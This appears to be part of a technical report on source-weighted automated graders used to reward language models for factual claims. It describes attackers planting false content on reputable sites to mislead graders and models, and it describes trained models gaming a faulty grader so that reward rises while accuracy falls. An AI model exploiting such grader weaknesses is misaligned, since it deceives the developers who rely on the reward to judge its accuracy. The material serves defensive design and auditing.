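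Using separate rates for national and local news would fix the averages in the table but not the copied claims, because the grader treats those exactly like true ones. A developer who could identify the copied claims would do better to correct the evidence. Separate rates also require enough labelled claims in every group.

Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the formula can't remove bias from errors linked to an answer's content. They tested one such case on math problems, where the grader rejected 5% of correct answers in some formats and 45% in others. Accuracy averaged 31% with the correction and 18% without it, so the correction can help even when the assumption doesn't hold perfectly. But the false support rate was 20% for every format, so no format gave the model a reliable way to earn credit for wrong answers, whereas a trusted domain might.

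A common training method subtracts the average reward for a group of answers from each reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. The correction shifts and scales every reward in the same way, so this normalization cancels it completely. Cai and colleagues therefore use the corrected rewards without normalizing them.

### False content on reputable sites

A good rating also makes a site attractive to people who want to spread false claims. They may use its comment pages or paid articles, mislead its reporters, imitate its name, or take over its domain if it lapses. The grader then gives the resulting page the weight that the publisher earned with other work.

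Language models are especially easily swayed by sources that seem credible. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* found that a false claim changed models' answers far more often when it came from an apparently credible outside source than when a user stated it as a belief.

Schlichtkrull tested 19 models on 60 invented documents containing false or misleading content about subjects such as charities, health and finance. The models had to decide whether to include each document in a summary for a user. Without help, they included between 62% and 98% of the documents. A warning about the source lowered GPT-4.1's rate from 90% to 25%, and adding a sentence that refuted the document lowered it to 7%. Source information can therefore be a strong defence, but every warning in this test was justified. The test included no false documents from sites with a good record, where source information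 would mislead. It also included no honest documents, so a model that rejected everything would have got a perfect result.

The grader should therefore not let one highly weighted page settle a surprising claim by itself, unless the page is a primary source that the grader can verify. It should also rate user posts and paid articles separately from a site's own reporting, and flag a site whose content or ownership changes suddenly.

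### Keeping the weights up to date

The developer should recheck every rating on a schedule and whenever a site changes owner or editorial policy. Each training run should use one dated copy of the ratings, because updating them partway through would change the reward for reasons unrelated to the model. The developer should also repeat the group comparisons and swap tests after any change to the ratings, search engine, judging model or prompt.

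The bias checks also need repeating as the trained model changes, because a grader's accuracy depends on what it judges. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, a grader caught 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% from stronger ones. A second automated grader is useful for comparison, but its errors are likely to overlap with the first one's.

Human reviewers should therefore check a random sample of accepted claims from each group, looking beyond the pages the grader used. If they check 300 and find no errors, the false share of accepted claims is probably below 1%. Reviewers can also look for tricks in a smaller sample of the highest-scoring answers, but the developer should leave that sample out of the error rate because it isn't random. Reviewers also need to check some rejected claims to find true local stories that the weights have suppressed.

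Checked answers can also guide training. Moya and colleagues used them to correct a language model whose reward was rising while its accuracy fell, and accuracy began to rise again. Egashira and colleagues periodically replaced the faulty grader with a perfect one. Doing this every ten steps prevented most of the milder damage, but the "python" error still caused a collapse unless the perfect grader scored every second step. Perfect grading is rarely possible for claims about the world, so a developer may have to stop training when the reward keeps rising but accuracy on the human-checked sample does not.
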